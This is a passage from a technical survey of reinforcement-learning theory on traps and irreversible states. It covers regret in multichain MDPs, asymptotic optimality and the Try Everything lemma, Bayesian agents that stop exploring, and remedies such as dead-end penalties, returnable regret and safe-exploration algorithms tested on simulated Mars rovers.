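Boone and Maillard prove that in communicating MDPs, every consistent learner has a regret of at least K(M)·ln T plus lower-order terms, where K(M) is a constant that measures how hard the MDP M is to learn. Boone then gives an algorithm that achieves this constant in every communicating MDP. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) includes the restriction to communicating MDPs in its definition of "no-regret", which requires a learner's regret to be sublinear in all communicating MDPs of a given set.

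Boone's proofs count regret in a way that would change its meaning if someone applied it to traps. With b* for the optimal bias, every action has a Bellman gap,

g*(s) + b*(s) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a)·b*(s′).

In a communicating MDP, the gaps are never negative, and expected start-state regret equals the expected sum of the gaps up to a bounded error. In a multichain MDP, the sum of the gaps corresponds to current-state regret instead, because each gap contains the gain of the state the agent is in. A researcher who defined regret as the sum of the gaps would therefore change the benchmark from the start state's gain to the current state's gain without saying so.

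Weakly communicating MDPs are usually the most general class considered. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) studies agents that must also satisfy constraints, such as a budget. Its central result relies on a policy that keeps the agent circulating through a single closed region, and a multichain MDP may have no such policy.

Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, define regret for all finite MDPs, with the gain of the first state as the benchmark. They want a policy that does well in the worst of several possible MDPs, and prove that any policy with sublinear regret in all of them is optimal for that worst case. They use a version of the two doors to show that such a policy need not exist.

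For weakly communicating MDPs, Wang and Si construct such a policy from algorithms whose regret is small with high probability. They divide time into epochs of doubling length, and at the start of each epoch the agent discards its data and runs a fresh copy of the algorithm. The regrets of the epochs can be added up because the gain is the same whichever state the agent restarts in. But if an early epoch ended in the pit, all later ones would start there and lose 0.6 at every step.

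Yu and Heidt tackle multichain MDPs directly, but they aim to find a good policy and don't measure the reward the agent loses while learning. Their algorithm requires the transition graph, which shows where each action can lead but not how likely each outcome is. It uses the graph to find the regions where an agent could stay forever, learns the best gain within each, and then determines whether to stay in each region or leave. In the home and the pit, the regions are H, with a gain of 0.6, and P, with a gain of 0. The only way out of H is the jump, which leads to a lower gain, so the algorithm's policy is to stay. Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm's estimates converge to g*(s) in every state, and that from some point on its policy has the optimal gain from every state.

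To learn that P gives no reward, however, the algorithm needs data from P. Yu and Heidt note that a single run may not visit all the relevant parts of a multichain MDP, so the data may have to come from several runs, several agents or a simulator. A lone agent could tell from the graph that P has no exit, but not whether the rewards there are high or low. If it jumped to find out, its final policy would be correct in both states, but it could never return home, where the correct action is to work.

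Other work lets the agent get help. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* treats a reset as an action the agent can choose, and measures how safely the agent learns by how many resets it uses. If a reset brought the agent home from the pit in one step, the diameter would be 1 and a plain jump would lose at most 1.2 units of reward, plus any penalty for the reset itself. Plaut and colleagues keep the trap inescapable and let the agent ask a mentor before it acts.

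## Why asymptotically optimal agents must try everything, traps included

The regret bounds in the last section are for MDPs with finitely many states, and many tasks don't fit that model. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, which never returns to the same state as a conversation goes on. For such tasks, theorists consider every environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They ask for asymptotic optimality, meaning the agent should eventually act as well as possible from wherever it is. Like current-state regret, this criterion measures the agent against what is still reachable. But an agent that meets it in every computable environment has to keep exploring, and under one mild assumption this exploration will take it into any trap that stays within its reach.

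### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

The two standard definitions come from Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. Let h be the history before step t, which is everything the agent has done, seen and earned so far. Let V_π(h) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect from then on, and V*(h) the most that any policy could expect after the same history, both on the scale of one step's reward. The agent's shortfall at step t is

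V*(h) − V_π(h).

A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in every environment in the class, its shortfall goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of its shortfalls over steps 1 to t goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of time they take up goes to zero. Asymptotic optimality in mean, which Leike uses for recoverable environments, requires the expected shortfall to go to zero.

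In all three versions, h is the history the agent itself has produced. An agent that has taken the plain jump therefore has no shortfall from the next step on, because no policy earns anything in the pit. It passes both the strong and the weak test in this environment.

Hutter earlier used a stricter property, self-optimising, which requires the shortfall to vanish along every possible history, not only the agent's own. Lattimore and Hutter call it substantially stronger than strong asymptotic optimality. But it doesn't detect traps any better, because the shortfall is zero on every history that ends in the pit.

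In the paper that introduced the definitions, Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that an agent would count as optimal even if it "actively undertook" a policy that led to a hell it couldn't escape. They thought this flaw was unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps, and noted that it also affects the "PAC" (probably approximately correct) algorithms for finite MDPs, a family that includes those with bounds on Kakade's count. Leike observes that the criterion gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and advises treating it with some skepticism. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017), which describes a software demonstration of such agents, gives the same advice.

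Leike nevertheless finds no better criterion for general environments. Sublinear regret is impossible there, and Bayesian performance depends on the choice of prior. Every policy is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Asymptotic optimality is the only criterion on Leike's list that can be defined without a prior and that some agents meet and others fail.

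### Exploration that fades but never ends

A strongly optimal agent has to explore less and less, because exploring reduces its reward, but it can't stop, because it may not yet have found the best course of action. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can meet both requirements in all computable environments if the discount weights are also computable.

In the proof, the action "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down", since each would put its value a fixed amount below 1/2. Let T be a step after which it makes none. A second environment is identical up to step T, but after T a long run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never notices the difference, and its shortfall is at least 1/4 at every step after T.

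This argument need not apply to an agent that randomizes its actions, because its chance of exploring can go to zero while it still explores infinitely often. Inq (for "inquisitive"), an agent that Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, achieves strong asymptotic optimality this way. At each step it estimates how much it would learn from exploratory "expeditions" of various lengths, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to explore.

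To see what such a schedule does at the edge of the pit, suppose that an agent at home jumps with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t and works otherwise. The chance that it is still at home after T steps is

(1/2) × (2/3) × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1).

After 1,000 steps, only one agent in a thousand remains at home. An agent works for 6.5 steps on average, and so earns about 3.9 instead of 600. If the probability of jumping were 1/(t + 1)² instead, half of all agents would stay at home forever, but they would also never discover a wonderful place if the jump led to one. To be certain of finding such a place, an agent must be certain to jump eventually, which also makes it certain to fall into the pit if the jump leads there.

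Lattimore and Hutter's agent, which is weakly optimal in deterministic environments if γ is fixed, explores in bursts of random actions. It starts a burst at step t with probability 1/t, so it always explores at step 1. With two actions, the agent has at least a 62.5% chance of being in the pit by the end of step 2.

### The Try Everything lemma

Leike argued informally that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains hidden treasure. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) turned this into a theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume the true environment offers "no heaven", meaning the agent's value doesn't come arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. The home satisfies this assumption because the best policy there earns 0.6 per step. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, as long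 as its rewards aren't near 1 for nearly the whole of its effective horizon.

The main step is the Try Everything lemma, which applies to any plan of action that a program can compute, any number of steps m, and any type of situation that a program can recognise and that keeps recurring. With probability 1, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent infinitely often follows the plan for m consecutive steps, starting from that type of situation.

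Suppose, for example, that the dangerous job at home, with its 1% chance per step of an accident that leads to the pit, now pays nothing. An agent that knew this would never take it. Suppose that a learning agent has some chance of taking it exactly 20 times, surviving, and then working safely forever. To show that this agent isn't strongly optimal, Cohen and colleagues would compare two environments:

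- In the real one, the dangerous job never pays.
- In an imagined one, everything is the same until the agent takes the dangerous job for the 21st time, and from then on every reward is 1.

The second environment is computable if the first is, so the agent's guarantee has to cover both. Until the agent takes the job a 21st time, it sees the same things with the same probabilities in both environments, so it is equally likely to stop at 20 tries in either. In the second environment, one more try is worth 1 and safe work is worth 0.6, so if the agent stops at 20, it falls short by 0.4 forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The chance of stopping at 20 must therefore be zero, and the same reasoning applies to every other finite number of tries.

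For plans of several steps, the proof uses induction. If the agent carries out the first m − 1 steps infinitely often, the imagined environment gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent follows them with the last step one more time.

The No Heaven assumption ensures that the imagined environment offers more reward than the agent already earns. If the agent were already earning 1 at every step, an environment that gave 1 per step would be no improvement, and the agent could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues point out that the known asymptotically optimal agents don't stop even then, so the lemma holds for them without the assumption.

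The proof does not depend on how likely the imagined environment is. Nothing in the agent's experience needs to suggest that the 21st try is special. The environment only has to belong to the class, because the requirement of asymptotic optimality applies equally to every environment in the class, however implausible.

### Happens or becomes inaccessible

The following theorem applies to any event. In an environment without heaven, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, see the event happen or become inaccessible. An event remains accessible if a recognisable situation recurs infinitely often and, each time it does, following the same computable plan for k steps brings about the event with probability at least ε. The number of steps k and the probability ε are fixed, and ε is above zero.

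By the lemma, an agent in this position follows the plan infinitely often. The chance that the event still hasn't happened after n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which goes to zero. For the dangerous job, ε is 0.01, so about 37% of agents survive 100 tries and 0.004% survive 1,000. For the plain jump, ε is 1, so the event happens on the first try. An agent that stayed at home forever would have the jump available at every step, so by the lemma it would have to take it. The probability that it stays at home forever is therefore zero.

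Cohen and colleagues apply the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". They deliberately leave the definition of destruction open. The theorem holds whether it means that all later rewards are 0 or that later observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent "incapacitated". They think a capable real-world agent with no way left to destroy itself would have lost much of its freedom to act, since even a pen gives a person the means.

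The word "incapacitated" doesn't always fit. If someone fenced off the pit before the agent jumped, the pit would become inaccessible, yet the agent could go on earning 0.6 per step. The same applies if the dangerous job gets safer with practice. Suppose the chance of an accident at the nth try is 1/(n + 1)². Half of all agents would then do the job infinitely often without an accident. The accident counts as inaccessible because its probability doesn't stay above any fixed ε, but these agents can still do everything they could before. The theorem also applies to an environment with two pits, where an agent that falls into one makes the other inaccessible, and here the word is accurate.

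The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it applies only if the situation in which the event is accessible recurs on more than a vanishing fraction of steps. Suppose the agent can take the jump only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A strongly optimal agent must still take it eventually, but a weakly optimal agent can refuse forever, even though the jump might lead to a reward of 1 per step. If the jump did lead there and γ = 0.99, each refused offer would add at most 40 to the sum of the agent's shortfalls, most of it in the few hundred steps before the offer. By step 1,000,000 there have been 20 offers, so the average shortfall is at most 0.0008, and it keeps falling. In the original example the jump is available at every step at home, so a weakly optimal agent has to take it too.

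### How three agents end up in the pit

Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that have guarantees of this kind and explore for different reasons. Suppose each agent assigns a 99% probability to the jump leading to the pit and a 1% probability to it giving a reward of 1 per step forever. Working at home doesn't change these beliefs, because the two environments look the same until the agent jumps.

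The first agent uses Thompson sampling. From time to time it samples an environment from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were true. Each sample has a 1% chance of being the environment in which jumping is best, so 63% of these agents have jumped after 100 samples.

The second, BayesExp, explores whenever the most it could expect to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. The expected information from the jump is

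0.01·ln(100) + 0.99·ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.056,

measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. This number stays the same for as long as the agent remains at home, so the threshold eventually drops below it and BayesExp jumps.

Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. If its exploration constant is 1, it jumps with probability at least 5.6% at each step, and more than 99% of such agents are in the pit within 100 steps. Inq's chance of exploring goes to zero in the long run, as its proof requires, because an agent has only a finite amount to learn, but it can learn about the jump only by jumping.

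Cohen and colleagues simulated three agents on a small grid with traps and found that all three kept exploring until they fell into one. They propose leaving exploration to a mentor instead.

They describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but Leike proved only that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is also weakly optimal. The argument about the plain jump holds either way, because an agent that is optimal in mean must also jump eventually with probability 1. If it had a positive chance of staying at home forever, it would have the same chance in an environment where the jump pays 1 per step, and its expected shortfall there wouldn't go to zero.

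### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent can wait before jumping. If an agent jumps with probability 1/(t + 1,000,000) at step t, 99.9% of such agents have not jumped after 1,000 steps, and half have not jumped after a million. All of them will jump eventually, but someone who plans to switch the agent off after 1,000 steps faces little risk. Leike remarks that an asymptotically optimal agent can be arbitrarily lazy, because any finite number of steps is irrelevant to the criterion. For the same reason, no test of finite length can show whether an agent is asymptotically optimal.

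The event must also remain accessible. At Hutter's two doors, the agent chooses only once. If it takes the good door, it can no longer take the bad one, so the theorem doesn't imply that it will come to harm. The good door also leads to a reward of 1 forever, so the No Heaven assumption fails. The danger comes from choices the agent faces repeatedly, because it stays safe only if it avoids the trap every time.

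The most restrictive condition is that the guarantee must hold in every computable environment. The proof uses this condition to ensure that the imagined environment belongs to the class. If the agent's designers can exclude some environments in advance, whether the agent must still enter the trap depends on which environments remain.

| Environments the agent can't rule out | Does asymptotic optimality require the jump? |
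|---|---|
| The jump leads to the pit | No |
| The jump leads to the pit, or to a hut that pays 0.3 per step forever | No |
| The jump leads to the pit, or to a palace that pays 1 per step forever | Yes |
| Every computable environment | Yes, and it requires endless repetition of any risky action that remains available |

In the first two rows, working is the best policy in every environment of the class, so an agent that works forever has no shortfall. In the third row, the same agent has a shortfall of 0.4 in the world with the palace. More generally, an asymptotically optimal agent has to try a dangerous action if the class contains an environment that looks exactly like the true one until the agent tries the action, and in which the action leads to more reward than avoiding it.

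Restricting the class to finite MDPs doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that doesn't know where the jump leads still can't rule out the palace. When moves involve chance, the agent also needs to repeat its experiments forever. Suppose it gives up on an action after 20 failures. In another finite MDP, the same action might lead to the palace half the time and otherwise do nothing. The probability of 20 failures in a row would then be about one in a million, but the strong criterion requires success with probability 1.

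A narrower class doesn't stop the agent from jumping either. Asymptotic optimality permits the jump in all four rows of the table, since the agent has no shortfall afterwards if it acts as well as it can from there. Whether it jumps therefore depends on why it explores. Cohen and colleagues note that Inq can work with a smaller class, but Inq explores for information, useful or not. If the pit and the hut are equally likely, it expects to learn 0.69 nats from the jump, so it will jump sooner or later, although neither place is better than home. Thompson sampling won't jump, because working is the best policy in every environment it could draw. Leike describes its exploration as more "reward-oriented" for this reason.

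Designers can also limit the class to environments without traps. Leike reports a theorem of Hutter's for finite MDPs that are ergodic in a strict sense, meaning the agent keeps returning to its starting state whatever policy it follows. In these MDPs, an agent that simply maximises expected reward according to its beliefs is strongly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows without limit. Exploring such an MDP from scratch takes a fixed number of steps, which become a shrinking fraction of the horizon, so the agent always has time to explore again.

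Cohen and colleagues doubt that results of this kind carry over to dangerous environments. An algorithm that assumes noise follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse when the noise doesn't, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe. They compare the situation with childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child could break an arm but not a neck. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describes the real world as non-ergodic, since people can't revisit their past.

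### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let him fly. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something enormous. An agent that weighs probabilities this way isn't asymptotically optimal.

The paper illustrates this with a Bayesian agent, which starts with probabilities for the possible environments, updates them as it learns and maximises its expected reward. It has two actions, and γ is 0.9. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other action, the test, either gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i = 0, 1, 2, .... The probability that the test gives 1 from the beginning is therefore 1/4.

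At step 0, an agent that always takes the safe action can expect 0.5 per step on the normalised scale. Suppose instead that it tries the test once. If the test pays, the agent continues with it forever, and otherwise it returns to the safe action for good. This plan is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

The factor 0.9 accounts for the first step's reward, which the agent loses if the test fails. Since 0.5875 is more than 0.5, never exploring can't be optimal for this agent.

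Now suppose that the agent tries the test at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later starting steps had a combined prior probability of 1/204, against 1/2 for "never", so the agent now gives "never" a probability of 102/103. Another test is worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

even if we assume that the agent gets 1 per step from that moment on whenever "never" is false. This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes the safe action. Because the safe action teaches it nothing about the test, its beliefs don't change and it never explores again.

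The same calculation shows that one failure at step 8 or later ends exploration permanently. After a failed test at step n, the probability that the test will ever succeed is 1/(n + 3), and another test can be worthwhile only if this probability is above 1/11.

If the true starting step is 200, an agent whose last test failed at step 100 has a shortfall of 0.5 at every step from 200 on, so it is neither strongly nor weakly asymptotically optimal. It has still chosen well by its own beliefs, because another test would lose about 0.05 in expected value and gain at most 0.005.

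This example has no trap, and a test loses the agent a single reward of 0.5. The case for caution is much stronger when there is a pit. If the plain jump leads to a palace with probability p and to the pit otherwise, it is worth p, while working at home is worth 0.6. The Bayesian agent jumps only if it thinks the palace is more than 60% likely. An asymptotically optimal agent has to jump however small p is, as long as its class includes an environment with the palace.

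AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, is a Bayesian agent of this type. According to Lattimore and Hutter, Hutter had conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that it eventually stops exploring. This looked like a defect in AIXI, and Lattimore and Hutter expected adding an exploration component to fix it. Given their own theorem, Cohen and colleagues call it "reasonable behavior" for AIXI to decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

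Leike gives an example in which constant exploration loses a lot of reward even without traps. An agent has 101 levers to choose from. The first always gives a reward of 0.999. One of the other 100 gives 1 and the rest give 0, but the agent doesn't know which one gives 1. With γ = 0.99, the Bayesian agent pulls the first lever every time and loses 0.1 over 100 steps compared with always pulling the best lever. An agent that uses Thompson sampling tries about 50 levers before it finds the best one, and loses about 50.

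However, whether a Bayesian agent's caution is sensible depends on its prior. Suppose AIXI has one of Leike's priors that stop exploration, and its task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. It can get stuck with a policy that is right only a third of the time, whereas random guessing would be right half the time. Like the agent that sensibly stays out of the pit, this agent fails to be asymptotically optimal because it has stopped exploring.

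## Repairs that charge for lost options or narrow the set of rival policies

Current-state regret and asymptotic optimality both leave out what an agent loses by entering a trap. An evaluator can include that loss in the score without giving the agent any help. Two of the repairs below add a penalty for entering a trap, another changes which policies the agent is compared with, and the last evaluates the policy the agent learned instead of the rewards it collected.

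### Reporting the lost gain

The simplest repair is to report current-state regret together with the term that it omits:

lost-gain charge = the sum, over t, of (T − t) · (g*(s_t) − g*(s_{t+1})).

The two numbers add up to start-state regret, but they show different kinds of failure. Over 1,000 steps, with a home whose best job pays 0.6 on average:

| Agent | Current-state regret | Lost-gain charge |
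|---|---|---|
| Always does the job that pays 0.5 | 100 | 0 |
| Takes the plain jump at step 1 | 0.6 | 599.4 |
| Works at the best job, then takes the paid jump at step 11 | −0.4 | 593.4 |

The agent in the wrong job could still improve by switching to the better one. The other two agents have nothing left to improve.

When moves involve chance, the charge also includes luck. An evaluator who wants to judge only the agent's decisions can replace g*(s_{t+1}) with its expected value given the action taken. The average charge stays the same, and no action then has a negative charge. For example, each step at the dangerous job carries a 1% risk of the pit, which lowers the expected gain by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. At step 1 of 1,000, the charge is 999 × 0.006, or about 6, compared with the job's extra pay of 0.05.

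Plaut and colleagues similarly split regret in multichain MDPs into an action-based part and a state-based part, and bound each separately. Their bound on the state-based part has an extra factor of T, which is expected if a single wrong move can affect the reward at every later step.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) derives a related formula for the difference in gain between two policies. One part comes from the states that the agent keeps revisiting, and the other from the states it eventually leaves for good. In the second part, the value of an action is the long-run average reward that follows it. Suppose that in the multichain sketch one policy goes from A to C with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, and both otherwise go to B. Their gains from A are 0.86 and 0.7. The whole difference of 0.16 comes from A, although the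 agent spends only one step there.

Reporting the charge means the loss from the trap is counted again, but the impossibility result for the two doors then applies again too, because the charge for the wrong door is T − 1. Researchers can therefore measure the charge, but they can't promise that it will be small in every environment. To compute it, they need to know g* for every state the agent visits, which is easy in a simulated test environment but may be impossible for a robot at work.

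### A fixed price for a dead end

Planning researchers have met a similar difficulty in stochastic shortest path problems, where each action has a cost and an agent tries to reach a goal with the lowest expected total cost. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes how to find dead ends by ignoring the costs, computing the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state, and marking the states where it is zero.

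An agent in a dead end accumulates cost forever, so its total cost is infinite. Unlike current-state regret, total cost therefore reflects the mistake. But if every policy has some risk of reaching a dead end, every policy has an infinite expected cost, and we can't use expected cost to identify the best one.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) assigns a finite penalty D to ending up in a dead end. Its example is someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A regular flight with a connection is cheaper but might arrive too late. Since missing the concert costs no more than the price of the concert ticket, the regular flight is the sensible choice.

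Simply adding D whenever the agent enters a dead end can give odd results. Suppose D is 100, and the only action in some state costs 10.1 and leads to the goal with probability 0.1 and to a dead end otherwise. The expected cost of that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, so it looks worse than a dead end even though the agent might still reach the goal. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up. Whenever its expected cost would be D or more, it pays D and stops. The lowest cost J(s) from a state then satisfies

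J(s) = the smaller of D and the minimum over actions a of [cost(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · J(s′)].

This amounts to adding an action that ends the task from any state at a cost of D, so standard algorithms for shortest path problems still work.

For the home and the pit, we can add D to current-state regret when the agent enters the pit. With D = 100, the plain jump has a total of 100.6, whenever it happens. The reward that the agent actually loses depends on how many steps remain:

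| Step of the plain jump | Steps remaining | Reward lost after the jump | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 989 | 593.4 | 100 |
| 501 | 499 | 299.4 | 100 |
| 833 | 167 | 100.2 | 100 |
| 951 | 49 | 29.4 | 100 |

A penalty of 100 equals the loss over about 167 steps (100/0.6), so it is too low when more steps than that remain and too high when fewer do. As T grows, the penalty adds less and less to the average regret per step, so an agent that jumps still has zero average regret in the limit. To match the loss, the penalty would have to be 0.6 times the number of steps remaining, which is the same as the lost-gain charge.

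A fixed penalty also can't deter every bad gamble. Suppose a job at home gives a reward of 0.9 per step and has a 0.1% chance per step of an accident that leads to the pit. An agent that always does this job lasts 1,000 steps on average before the accident and earns 300 more than the benchmark in that time. After the penalty of 100 for the accident, its expected regret is about −200. But over 10,000 steps it collects only about 900, while an agent in the safe job collects 6,000. Raising the penalty to 1,000 would deter this gamble, but not one with the same reward and a 0.01% chance of an accident per step.

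Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem with a goal has a threshold for the dead-end penalty, D, above which the best policies are the same as under an infinite penalty. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. If D is 4, the risky action has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, the same as the safe one, so an agent could choose either. If D is above 4, only the safe action is best.

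They know of no principled way to choose the penalty D but report that a good value is usually easy to guess. On 21 benchmark problems from planning competitions, D = 500 gave a policy that was also optimal under an infinite penalty, and the computation was at least ten times faster. In these tests, the planner was given all the probabilities in advance.

With an infinite penalty, the agent first maximizes its probability of reaching the goal and considers cost only to break ties. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end is a climber's death. Applied to the home, the same rule would forbid a jump that led with probability 0.999 to a palace with a reward of 1 per step, and otherwise to the pit, even though the jump has an expected gain of 0.999, compared with 0.6 for working.

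Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, use a penalty of this kind for an agent that has to learn the probabilities. The agent repeats the task many times from the same starting state, and its regret is the total cost of the episodes minus the expected cost of an optimal policy over the same number of episodes. Because each episode ends only at the goal, entering a single dead end would make the regret infinite. To handle dead ends, they also assume that the agent knows an upper bound J on the optimal cost from the starting state and can end an episode from any state at a cost of J.

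In episode k, the algorithm tries to reach the goal for 6·(J/c)·ln(2√k) steps, where c is the smallest cost of a step, and then pays to get out if it hasn't succeeded. With J = 100 and c = 1, this is about 1,800 steps in episode 100. Ignoring other factors, the regret over K episodes grows like J^1.5·√K. But an agent that can always buy its way out is never in a trap. The pit has no such exit. If someone offered the agent in the pit a trip home for 100, it would be worth buying with more than 167 steps left, and 100 would then be a fair charge for the mistake.

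### Rivals that can return

Another approach is to keep the benchmark at the first state but compare the agent only with policies that can always get back there:

returnable regret = T · (the best gain from s_1 among policies that can always return to s_1) − rewards collected.

In the home and the pit, the only such policy is to keep working, which has a gain of 0.6. The benchmark stays at 0.6 after the agent jumps, so the plain jump at step 11 of 1,000 has a regret of 594, which equals the full loss.

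Now suppose the agent doesn't know whether the jump leads to the pit or to the palace. No rival policy jumps, since neither place has a way back. An agent that works forever therefore has zero regret in both worlds, which no algorithm can achieve with start-state regret. The drawback is that missed opportunities don't count as regret. If the jump leads to the palace, the agent that keeps working gives up 0.4 per step and still has zero regret. An agent that jumps at step 1 has a regret of 600 − 999 = −399 if it lands in the palace and 600 if it lands in the pit.

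The idea of returning comes from work on safe exploration, where researchers use it to restrict the agent's own behaviour. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, compare it to a skier who avoids a valley without a lift. They suppose that somebody recalls the agent at a random time. A policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that then brings the agent home with probability at least δ:

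E(probability that the return policy reaches home from the state at recall) ≥ δ.

The expected value averages over the recall time, chance in the moves, and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. After each step, the recall comes with probability 1 − γ.

The return policy has to be the same for all the MDPs that the agent considers possible. Moldovan and Abbeel show why with a case where the agent knows that one of two routes leads back. Each possible MDP has a suitable return policy, but the agent doesn't know which one to follow.

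The agent also cannot simply replace the unknown probabilities with their averages. Suppose the way home is open with probability 0.8 and otherwise permanently blocked. In the averaged model, every attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is certain to get home eventually, but in reality it has a 20% chance of being stuck.

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their algorithm therefore enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. It uses the averaged model but subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at every step. For the route that is open with probability 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per attempt. Under the averaged model, the expected number of attempts is 1.25, so the estimated chance of getting home is 1 − 1.25 × 0.32 = 0.6. This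 makes the algorithm too cautious, but it never accepts an unsafe policy as safe.

They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars of 2 km by 1 km for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down slopes that it couldn't climb, so a crater could trap it. The researchers measured how much it reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map:

| Required safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
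|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover using the averaged model without the penalty did as badly, even with the safety level δ set to 0.98. Full safety (δ = 1) was impossible on this terrain.

A safety level below 1 allows some risk of getting trapped. With γ = 0.99, a plan to work for 389 steps and then jump is 0.98-safe, because the recall has probably come by then. The algorithm replans after every step, so the agent needn't carry out such a plan, but it is also allowed to take new risk each time. If it took a 2% risk at each of 100 decisions, its chance of avoiding every accident would be 13%. The definition also sets no limit on how long the return takes. If the pit had a ladder that worked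 once in a million attempts, the jump would be perfectly safe under this definition. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a stricter version that requires the agent to return within a fixed number of steps.

### Safe, reachable and returnable states

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, define a set of permitted states instead of permitted policies. Moves involve no chance, and the agent knows where each one leads. It doesn't know how safe each state is. Every state s has a safety value r(s), which must be at least some threshold h, and the agent gets a noisy measurement of it by going there. It begins in a set of states S that it knows to be safe. It may add a state s if all of the following hold:

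- Safe: some state s′ in S satisfies r(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the states, L is the fastest rate at which safety can change with distance, and ε allows for measurement error.
- Reachable: one move leads from S to s.
- Returnable: a path leads from s back to S through states that also pass the safety test.

With h = 0, L = 1 per metre and no measurement error, a safety value of 3 in one place shows that every state within 3 metres is safe. The agent adds these states to its safe set, takes measurements there and repeats the test until the set stops growing. No method with the same accuracy could safely expand the set further.

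Turchetta and colleagues' algorithm, SafeMDP, estimates the safety values with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby places tend to have similar values. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed probability of failure, SafeMDP never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole permitted set after a finite number of measurements.

They too used terrain from Mars, an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover couldn't leave. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version without the returnability test soon reached a state with no safe path onward. A version without the safety test crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move. The researchers tuned the statistical model and used narrower margins of error than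 the theorem requires, so the proof doesn't cover this experiment.

In the home and the pit, SafeMDP would never jump, because P has no exit in its model. It would never enter the palace for the same reason, however safe the palace was. The returnability test also assumes that a safe place stays safe. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) drops this assumption and requires that the agent can move on to a state that will be safe at the next step, since the place it came from may have become dangerous.

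### What the agent has to know in advance

An evaluator can calculate returnable regret for any agent, but an agent can keep that regret small only if it can recognise a one-way move before making it. Suppose an agent has two actions at home and doesn't know which is work and which is the plain jump. Whatever it tries first, it faces the two doors again. If it chooses at random, its expected regret over 1,000 steps is 300.

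Both Mars experiments gave the rover information that ruled out such blind choices. Moldovan and Abbeel's rover started with a satellite height map and could measure heights from a distance. SafeMDP needs the map of moves, the initial safe set and the assumption that safety changes smoothly. Turchetta and colleagues say that visiting only safe states is impossible without some prior knowledge of this kind.

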